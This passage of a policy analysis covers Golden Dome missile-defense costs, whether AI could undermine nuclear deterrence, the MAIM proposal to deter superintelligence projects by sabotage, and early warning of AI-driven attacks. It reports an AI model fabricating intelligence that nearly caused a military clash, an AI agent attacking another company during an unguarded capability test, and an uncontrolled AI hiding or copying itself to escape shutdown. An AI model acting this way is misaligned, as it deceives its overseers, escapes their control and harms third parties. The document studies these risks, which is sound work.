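The last two figures are closer than they look, because one covers twice as many years as the other. Per year, they come to about $18.5 billion and $60 billion. They may also describe different systems. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the budget office worked from the capabilities in Trump's order because the administration had published no detailed design. The office called its analysis "one illustrative approach" (Hussein, 2026). Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups multiply the cost of older systems, while his office was "laser focused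 on affordability". He may be right that a smaller design would cost far less, but it would also stop fewer missiles.

Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 percent of the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for Golden Dome, or around $720 billion, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*. Without them, the system would still cost about $480 billion over 20 years.

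At $60 billion a year, Golden Dome would cost nearly two-thirds as much over the coming decade as all American nuclear forces, warning and command. The Fiscal Times' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026) reports that Congress had approved roughly $24 billion and that the White House wanted $15 billion a year for the next five years. Together, these sums would pay for most of what Guetlein described but only a small part of the system the budget office priced.

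Even with more money, Golden Dome would not provide complete protection. The Congressional Budget Office warned that the system "would not be an impenetrable shield" and could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

### The cost-exchange objection

The main objection is that Russia or China could add missiles for less than the United States would spend to stop them. The problem is worse for interceptors in space, which circle the Earth in about an hour and a half. A missile's motor burns for only a few minutes, so most interceptors would be too far away to reach it in time. If one in 100 is close enough, the defender needs 1,000 more interceptors for every ten missiles the enemy adds at one site. Even if each interceptor cost a tenth as much as a missile, the defender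 would spend $10 for every dollar the attacker spent. These numbers are illustrative, but the 1964 study found cost ratios of about one to one for defenses on the ground.

A partial defense can also worry an opponent that has no intention of attacking. The three layers in the example would let about 40 of 1,500 warheads through. If an American first strike had left Russia with only 50 warheads, the layers would let one or two through on average, and there would be a 25 percent chance that they stopped every one. Russian planners might therefore build more missiles to preserve their ability to retaliate, even if Americans regard the system as purely defensive.

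Supporters have a better answer for smaller attacks. Tom Karako, a missile-defense analyst, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that only nuclear weapons used to have the range to reach the United States from other continents. An enemy could now use conventional missiles to achieve a similar strategic effect, perhaps without provoking nuclear retaliation. Golden Dome is partly meant to defeat such an attack, which is another version of the seized-town problem. If a few conventional warheads got through, they would also do much less damage than a few nuclear ones.

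But the cost-exchange objection still applies, because an enemy could build more conventional missiles too. Supporters of missile defense often reply that an interceptor should be compared with the city it saves rather than with the missile it destroys. That comparison is fair for a single shot but a poor basis for planning a long competition, because a rival might restore the original danger at a lower cost and leave the United States poorer and no safer.

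A leaky defense is more useful when only some of the targets need to survive. If 200 warheads are aimed at 100 missile silos, stopping half of them at random would leave about a quarter of the silos untouched and their missiles available for retaliation. If the 200 warheads were aimed at cities, stopping half would still allow 100 nuclear explosions.

### When one strong defense is better

Suppose a government can afford either three layers that each stop half of all attacks or a single defense that stops 86 percent. If the layers fail independently, they let 12.5 percent of attacks through, slightly fewer than the 14 percent that get past the single defense. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, the layers let about 15 percent through, and the single defense is better.

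Concentrating defenses makes more sense if every attack has to pass through one place, because the attacker cannot go around them. It also makes sense if one target is worth far more than the others and the budget is small, as with the first six units in Powell's problem. High startup costs also favor concentration.

All this assumes that planners know how well each defense works. If there is a 20 percent chance that the strong defense turns out to be useless, it will let through 31 percent of attacks on average. If each of the three weaker layers independently has the same chance of being useless, together they will let through 22 percent. Spreading the money is better here because the planners are unlikely to be wrong about all three layers. But if the three designs rest on the same mistaken assumption, the figure rises to 30 percent, and the government gains almost nothing by building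 three defenses instead of one.

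## What advanced AI could do to nuclear deterrence

Countries spread their nuclear weapons among silos, submarines, trucks and aircraft partly because an enemy needs a different method to destroy each. Advanced AI could become a common cause of failure if it improved all of those methods at once.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that advanced AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", cut the rival's forces off from their commanders, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back. By contrast, Govind Pimpale (2026) of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in *An AI Capabilities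 Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that such an attack has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford it by the mid-2030s.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar doesn't work through seawater, and low-frequency sound travels far but arrives distorted and mixed with shipping noise. AI could combine weak evidence from sonar, from detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and from satellite radar that may pick up a faint wake on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which might detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine the satellites found.

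False contacts would be a serious problem for an AI searching for submarines. Suppose satellites search 20 million square miles for five submarines, and the AI wrongly reports a submarine in one of every million square miles. Each sweep produces 20 false contacts, or four for every real submarine, even if the AI misses none. The defender can add more by playing recorded submarine noise through underwater speakers. Most underwater drones also have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

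The US Navy had some success tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States could track almost all of them, but Winter-Levy thinks the Navy was never close to being able to destroy them all at once. Missing even one would matter because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

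Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which hide under nets and bridges or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to this search, because satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can examine. But a truck can drive away while a warhead is on its way. If it moves at speed *v* for time *t*, it could be anywhere within a circle:

area = π × (*v* × *t*)²

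During a 30-minute missile flight, a missile truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could reach any point in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometers. A submarine firing from close range could cut the flight to 10 minutes and the area to 140 square kilometers. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area. Trucks mostly keep to roads, so the search would be easier in practice, and an attacker who could redirect warheads in flight would need to hit a smaller area. The defender could also build decoys, cover roads with netting or, in a crisis, attack the satellites tracking the trucks.

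Pimpale accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. The attack he considers most feasible would come without warning in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. A country that feared this could keep more submarines and trucks on patrol, although that costs money and causes more accidents.

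### What missile defense would add

Missile defense could let an attacker's first strike succeed even if it missed a few weapons. Suppose the defender has five submarines at sea with 100 warheads each, and 100 trucks with one warhead each. The attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance of destroying each truck, and has already neutralized the defender's other nuclear weapons. The attacker also has the three-layer missile defense from the earlier example, which stops 97.3 percent of warheads.

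| Chance that no warhead lands from | Without missile defense | With missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| The five submarines | 77% | 79% |
| The 100 trucks | 37% | 97% |
| Both | 28% | 77% |

The defense nearly eliminates the threat from the trucks, because the one or two that survive fire only one missile each. It does little against the submarines, because a single surviving submarine fires enough warheads for some to get through. Even with assumptions this generous to the attacker, it has almost a one in four chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion.

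The failures may not be independent either. An attacker who used the same AI system to look for every truck could miss dozens because of one new kind of netting.

Actual defenses are much weaker than the one in the example. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. AI might help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to be trained on data from enemy missile tests, which the enemy can hide or falsify. A rival could also avoid missile defenses. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

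Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, a country could sensibly try to build more interceptors than its rival has missiles. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but his article predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At that price, the roughly 100,000 orbital interceptors he considers feasible would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion.

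Even a tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research, development and administration make up 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, the companies would still have to cut their production costs by 70 to 80 percent to reach a tenth of today's total. Pimpale argues that much of the production cost also goes to engineers and paperwork. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right, but the savings would have to extend to nearly every supplier.

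### Cyber attacks and false information

Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and also the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts. An AI-assisted attack might disable early warning or block orders. But to be ready to strike at the right moment, the attackers would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and if the defender found them there, it might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attackers also couldn't test their software on the real network.

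Pimpale largely agrees. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but that AI could find enough flaws in it to confuse or delay the people who use it. A delay would be enough in the plan he describes, because missiles from nearby submarines arrive quickly. The attacker would still have to worry about letters of last resort, advance authority and systems such as Perimeter.

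An AI system could also cause a crisis that no government intended. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

False information from AI has reportedly already come close to causing a military clash. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* relays a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 the American military received intelligence that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying nuclear weapons parts. Armed troops took off in aircraft to board it. Minutes before the operation, officials still checking the intelligence found that an AI model had made it up, apparently by combining secret intercepts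 with material from the internet. One person involved told CNN the mistake could have started a war with China.

Human checking only just worked in this case. The officials could also have let the ship sail for another day while they checked, but officers can't delay an incoming missile.

### Why the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming attack after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If it stays that short, China will have equally good AI long before the United States can finish preparing. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing, which he thinks could happen if better AI speeds up AI research and governments stop secrets from leaking. He acknowledges that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace.

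Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one country an advantage with how fast its rival adapts. Nets, decoys and faster trucks don't require advanced AI, so a country that is behind in AI may still adapt quickly. Hardware is also slow to deploy and hard to hide. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would probably notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit or sensors across the ocean. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centers, but one successful spy could ruin that plan.

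If AI suddenly let a country learn much more from the satellite images and intercepts it already collects, its rivals might not know that their missile trucks had become easier to find. Lalwani says her view of nuclear deterrence could change if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months. Pimpale's case is more persuasive in that situation, but submarines would remain a problem for it because existing data may not reveal them.

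The two sides also disagree about how much a leader would trust an attack that nobody can rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, and risk the country on it. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make the decision easier. He adds that a leader might not need to attack, since a rival that believed it had lost its deterrent might give in.

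Some strategists don't think a disarming strike has to be near-certain to succeed. China has about 620 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave 62, and one that destroyed 99 percent would leave six. Winter-Levy says most academics consider either outcome a catastrophe for the attacker. But the US has long pursued damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons can do, and by that standard losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI could improve damage limitation well before it made a disarming strike reliable.

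Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case on the evidence so far. Pimpale shows that known technologies might provide most of what is needed to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent if they became cheap enough, but his plan requires large savings, a lead that lasts for years and a rival that reacts slowly. Russia and China can't safely assume that these conditions won't be met, however, and their precautions could also be dangerous. Both sides expect threatened countries to build more weapons. Pimpale also expects them to rely more on launching before incoming warheads land, while Winter-Levy worries that they will give more commanders authority to fire. Pimpale adds that they might sabotage the leading country's AI projects, an idea behind the proposed deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

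### Chinese fears of American AI

Chinese military researchers already fear that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. *The New York Times* found this fear in a review of more than 100 Chinese studies, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

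The 90-second figure is a forecast by outsiders, not an American plan. La Nouvelle Tribune also cautions that the investigation doesn't show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing. But even an exaggerated fear could affect policy. China began expanding its arsenal about a decade ago so that enough weapons would survive a first strike, and it may be less willing to accept limits if it thinks AI has made its missiles easier to find.

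### AI in warning and command

It is easy to confuse what militaries are using with what they are considering. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several American projects:

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of missile launches | In service, with people interpreting the results |
| Machine-learning software to reject false missile tracks | Northrop Grumman was developing it for the Space Force in 2024 |
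| AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to develop it |
| AI to recognize faulty sensors or compare a launch with earlier ones | Proposed |

No country is known to let AI decide whether to launch. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said the Pentagon was modernizing nuclear command and integrating AI, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, but that doesn't mean AI will have a part in launch orders. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the more immediate danger is AI that predicts an enemy launch and picks targets to prevent it, because this could encourage a preemptive attack.

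Advanced AI could considerably improve early warning. Software that looks for unusual patterns might have recognized the faulty chip that caused the false alarms of 1980. Fewer false alarms would also make each remaining alarm more believable.

But AI learns from past cases, and no country has recorded a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to train and test the software on data from missile tests and simulations, which might not resemble a real attack. The software could also make a mistake that nobody can explain in the few minutes available. If the same AI model processed both satellite and radar data, the same error could make the two results agree, and officers would be more confident in them than they should be.

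### Human control and automated retaliation

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful because the two countries had not said this jointly before, but it covered only the final decision, not the use of AI to supply the evidence behind it. Philip Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told the *Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that it will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision whether to fire.

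No official talks on the subject followed. Presidents Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised to "engage in dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. They did not mention AI's role in nuclear weapons, according to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian account of the *Times* investigation.

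Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful and suggests that governments might agree more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions. But they would need something more specific than the 2024 statement. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One proposal is to physically separate launch systems from any network that runs AI, so that information can reach commanders only through one-way links and human operators. Other governments would have trouble verifying this, because they can't inspect software by satellite.

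A few writers want more automation. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and order a response that leaders had chosen in advance. An enemy could then gain little by striking too fast for a president to react. There is no public evidence that the United States has adopted the idea.

The proposal's safety depends on what would trigger a launch. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every 100 years. If a machine always fired on such an alarm, there would be a 26 percent chance of an accidental nuclear war within 30 years. If a president correctly rejected nine out of ten, the chance would be 3 percent. A system that waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory, as Perimeter was reportedly designed to do, would be much less likely to start a war by mistake. But it would give up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted, and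 submarines already allow later retaliation without giving a machine authority to launch.

### Fail-safe reviews

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review that takes account of AI. Such a review is a comprehensive, independent check on whether anyone could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. She argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person relies on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that people can't keep up without it. She thinks AI may mean reviewers can no longer assume that systems mostly behave as designed or that engineers can test them adequately.

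Lalwani also recommends reviewing nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially through cyber attack, and considers this worthwhile however fast AI develops. Reviewers could trace which warnings and intelligence assessments depend on the same model or data, since a shared model could be as easy to overlook as the shared relay station was in 1961. They would also have to repeat the work more often than for older equipment, because companies outside the government's direct control develop most advanced AI and can change a model between reviews.

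## Deterring states from dangerous AI projects

Fail-safe reviews help a country protect its nuclear forces from advanced AI, but a government could also try to stop rivals from building the most dangerous systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) proposed a way to do this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

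They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might be able to dominate every other state, and if it lost control of the system, everyone could be in danger. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project to build one before it is finished. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state knows this and so does not make a bid for dominance.

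Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy:

| Part | Whom or what it addresses | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Rival states | The threat of sabotage |
| Nonproliferation | Terrorists and criminals | Keeping AI chips and dangerous models out of their hands |
| Competitiveness | The country's own strength | Using AI to build up the economy and the military |

Each part covers a gap in the others. A standoff between two governments does little good if a terrorist group can steal the same model. A country that is already strong has less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

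But the first two parts partly conflict. Nonproliferation requires companies to guard their models closely, while MAIM requires rival governments to be able to spy on a project and damage it. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that people who favor MAIM might therefore avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Companies would then need enough security to stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service, which would be hard to maintain.

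### Preemption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which rival nuclear powers both have second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that the resemblance is limited. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM threatens to wreck an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

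The difference matters most when the evidence is doubtful. A president with submarines at sea can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but a government that waits too long to sabotage a rival's AI project may permanently lose its chance to do so.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival achieved dominance and 10 if it attacked the rival's project, whether or not the project was dangerous. If attacks always worked, the government would gain by attacking whenever it thought the chance of dominance was above 10 percent. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would not have led to dominance.

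MAIM works only if five conditions hold, so it is a necessary chain:

| Condition | In nuclear deterrence | In MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the danger | Satellites can count silos and detect launches | Data centers are visible, but new algorithms are not |
| They recognize it in time | A launch is a distinct event | Progress is gradual, and nothing corresponds to a launch |
| They can act effectively | A few surviving warheads can do terrible damage | Sabotage must stop every project that might succeed |
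| Others believe they would act | They would be answering an attack | They would be striking first |
| The conflict stays limited | Both sides try to avoid any direct attack | Limited attacks are part of the plan |

### Seeing the danger in time

Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too big and too hot to hide easily. But hardware may be a poor guide to progress, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it surprised them.

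Arnold worries that American analysts could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. They would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. A government that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information about its progress. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project can steal from it.

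Even with good intelligence, a government has to decide when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Companies could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Companies can't just avoid the relevant abilities, since a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too.

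Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think vague red lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies.

Their reply about ambiguity is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, even if nobody had agreed beforehand how much damage was too much, but a rival might not notice that a laboratory had stopped needing human researchers.

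Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must already be able to detect a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one. He would set the red line earlier, at things that are easier to monitor, such as factories that make advanced chips and large concentrations of computing power. A government could then act years sooner, but it would also block many harmless uses of AI.

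### Can sabotage stop a project?

Delaney's list of possible forms of sabotage includes cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to data centers, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and even nuclear explosions. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already disrupt a frontier project, because most laboratories have lax security and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links.

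Abecassis doubts that these methods would do more than delay it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither could halt the other's progress.

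A delay can still be valuable. If an attack every six months destroyed three months of work, a two-year project would take about four years. If both countries were delayed equally, though, neither would gain on the other, and both would still be heading for superintelligence.

Merely losing the project may also be too weak a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. So it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 10, success is worth 1,000, and sabotage works 95 percent of the time:

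0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40

Because the state still expects to gain, rivals could deter it only by stopping the project more than 99 percent of the time or by threatening something worse than sabotage. Strategists call the first deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks MAIM would need punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would make MAIM much more dangerous.

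Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and the threat might steer it away from the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion. This is a reasonable defense of a weaker claim, because making a race slower and somewhat safer doesn't necessarily prevent anyone from winning it.

### Willingness and escalation

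A state also might not carry out its threat. Cyberattacks are common, but bombing a company's data center in another nuclear-armed country would be an extraordinary step. China might reasonably fear American retaliation. It might also expect to catch up by stealing American models instead of attacking. American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

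Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", because they see sabotage as self-defense against an aggressive bid for dominance. A government whose data centers were sabotaged would be unlikely to agree.

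Supporters of MAIM propose an escalation ladder to keep the conflict limited. States would start with small, covert attacks and move to larger ones only if the rival continued its project. Each step would show that the threat was serious and leave time to negotiate. Supporters also propose building data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a war.

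NATO's plan for deliberate escalation used similar reasoning, but NATO would have escalated only after an enemy invasion. Under MAIM, a state might take the first step in peacetime, based on disputed intelligence. Each side could also decide to strike first because it feared that the other was about to attack its project. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They argue that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would make it easier to manage.

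### Delaney's odds

Oscar Delaney, who had previously criticized MAIM with Peter Wildeford, reduces the argument to three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the country that threatens sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
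| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance is 42 percent, the probability that the first two claims both hold, because the second claim already includes the delay. The 17-point difference covers cases in which China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. These cases are the most likely to lead to war, and on these estimates they are about two-thirds as likely as success.

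His numbers are personal judgments, and the first depends heavily on whether nuclear deterrence would survive. If China believed its missiles would still protect it from a superintelligent rival, it would have much less reason to attack American data centers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about a disarming strike are also a reason to doubt that MAIM describes how states would behave.

### Making projects harder to attack

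Some of the RAND critics have proposed nearly the opposite policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They draw on the Cold War changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. An AI industry that could survive sabotage might discourage attacks in the same way as missiles that could survive a first strike.

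Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Resilience would make MAIM's threat less effective. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic. The better policy depends on what happens to the country that comes second. If its nuclear weapons would still keep it safe, resilience looks better, because it removes a reason to attack and doesn't require anyone to judge a rival's progress correctly. If coming second would mean losing everything, a country might see its rival's new defenses as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before they were finished.

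### A survey that ranked deterrence first

"AI deterrence" can also mean discouraging attacks on a country's own AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked this kind of deterrence first. It called for a US strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets, for example by promising sanctions if one stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

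The researchers, mostly from RAND and the security company Irregular, interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society added to the list. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 68 projects, and participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.

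| Project | Average importance |
|---|---|
| National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI laboratories | 46.75 |
| Rules for how AI systems interact with the outside world | 46.00 |

The deterrence strategy's first-place ranking means little because it depended on a single rating. Participants could skip items, and the published average is possible only if nine people rated the strategy and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, its average would have fallen by 10 points and it would have come seventh. The researchers warn that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgments.

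The strategy did much worse on cost-effectiveness. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

In the second ranking, the deterrence strategy scored 0.18, outside the top ten. A public collection of AI security guidance scored highest, at 2.29, although its importance was rated only 8.75. This ranking is closer to a measure of marginal return, which suggests that the next dollar might do more good elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues still consider a deterrence framework feasible because it would need no new technology.

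This strategy resembles nuclear deterrence more than MAIM does, since the government would punish an attack after it happened. It also conflicts with MAIM. If the United States fully deterred sabotage of its own projects, China's threats would no longer restrain it, and only China would have to fear sabotage.

### Criminals and uncontrolled AI

Both kinds of deterrence assume an opponent that a government can identify and that has something to lose, but criminals often hide who they are. Suppose a thief expects to make $10 million from a stolen model and would consider prison as bad as losing $50 million. The threat of prison deters him only if he thinks the police have more than a 20 percent chance of catching him. The same threat may have no effect on a terrorist who expects to die.

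Gekker and colleagues report that the US government can usually identify who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. The government could pressure a country that shelters criminals, but that country may not know who the criminals are either.

Sabotage isn't much help once a model has been stolen. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data center, but running a stolen copy takes far less hardware, and the thieves can make more copies. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore rely on nonproliferation to deal with groups that might steal a model. It has to work before the theft, by keeping models secure and tracking advanced chips, much as governments track uranium.

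An AI system acting outside its operators' control is even harder to deter. Abecassis's conditions for deterrence require an opponent that weighs what it could gain and lose, and an AI might do this. But a government might not know what the system valued or whether it believed the threat. Threatening to shut it down could give it a reason to hide or copy itself elsewhere.

Deterrence can influence the people who build and run such a system. If the threat of sabotage persuaded a government to forbid unsupervised AI research, the ban would remove one of the more likely ways to lose control of a system. The threat might also persuade officials to hide an accident, because admitting that a system had escaped could invite an attack on the country's other AI projects.

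## Early warning and continuity against AI-driven attacks

Threats are unlikely to deter thieves who stay anonymous or an AI system that nobody controls. A government therefore also needs to notice an attack early and keep essential services running. Infrared satellites can detect a missile soon after launch, but an AI-driven attack may look like ordinary computer traffic for weeks. The first people who could notice it usually work for a private company.

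### Four sources of warning

Nothing warns of AI-driven attacks as fully as radar and satellites warn of missile attacks, but four sources of information could provide some warning. The times in the table are rough judgments.

| Source | What it can detect | Time before harm | Who learns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What a model is able to do, such as break into networks | Weeks or months before release | The developer |
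| Monitoring | What a system is doing now | Weeks to none | The developer's or customer's security staff |
| Incident reports | Failures that could happen again | None for the first victim, perhaps months for the next | Governments and other developers |
| Intelligence on foreign projects | New data centers, stolen models, secret research | Months or years, if it works | Intelligence agencies |

Capability tests give the longest reliable warning because they can show that a model is dangerous before criminals or rival states have anything similar. But the tests themselves can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) switches off some of a model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability, and during one such test in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked another company.

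Monitoring is the nearest equivalent to radar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) reviewed how companies monitor AI systems already in use and reported repeated calls for more guidance. Systems still in training or testing may get less attention than commercial products. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behavior as unsafe, but those safeguards were not running during the test.

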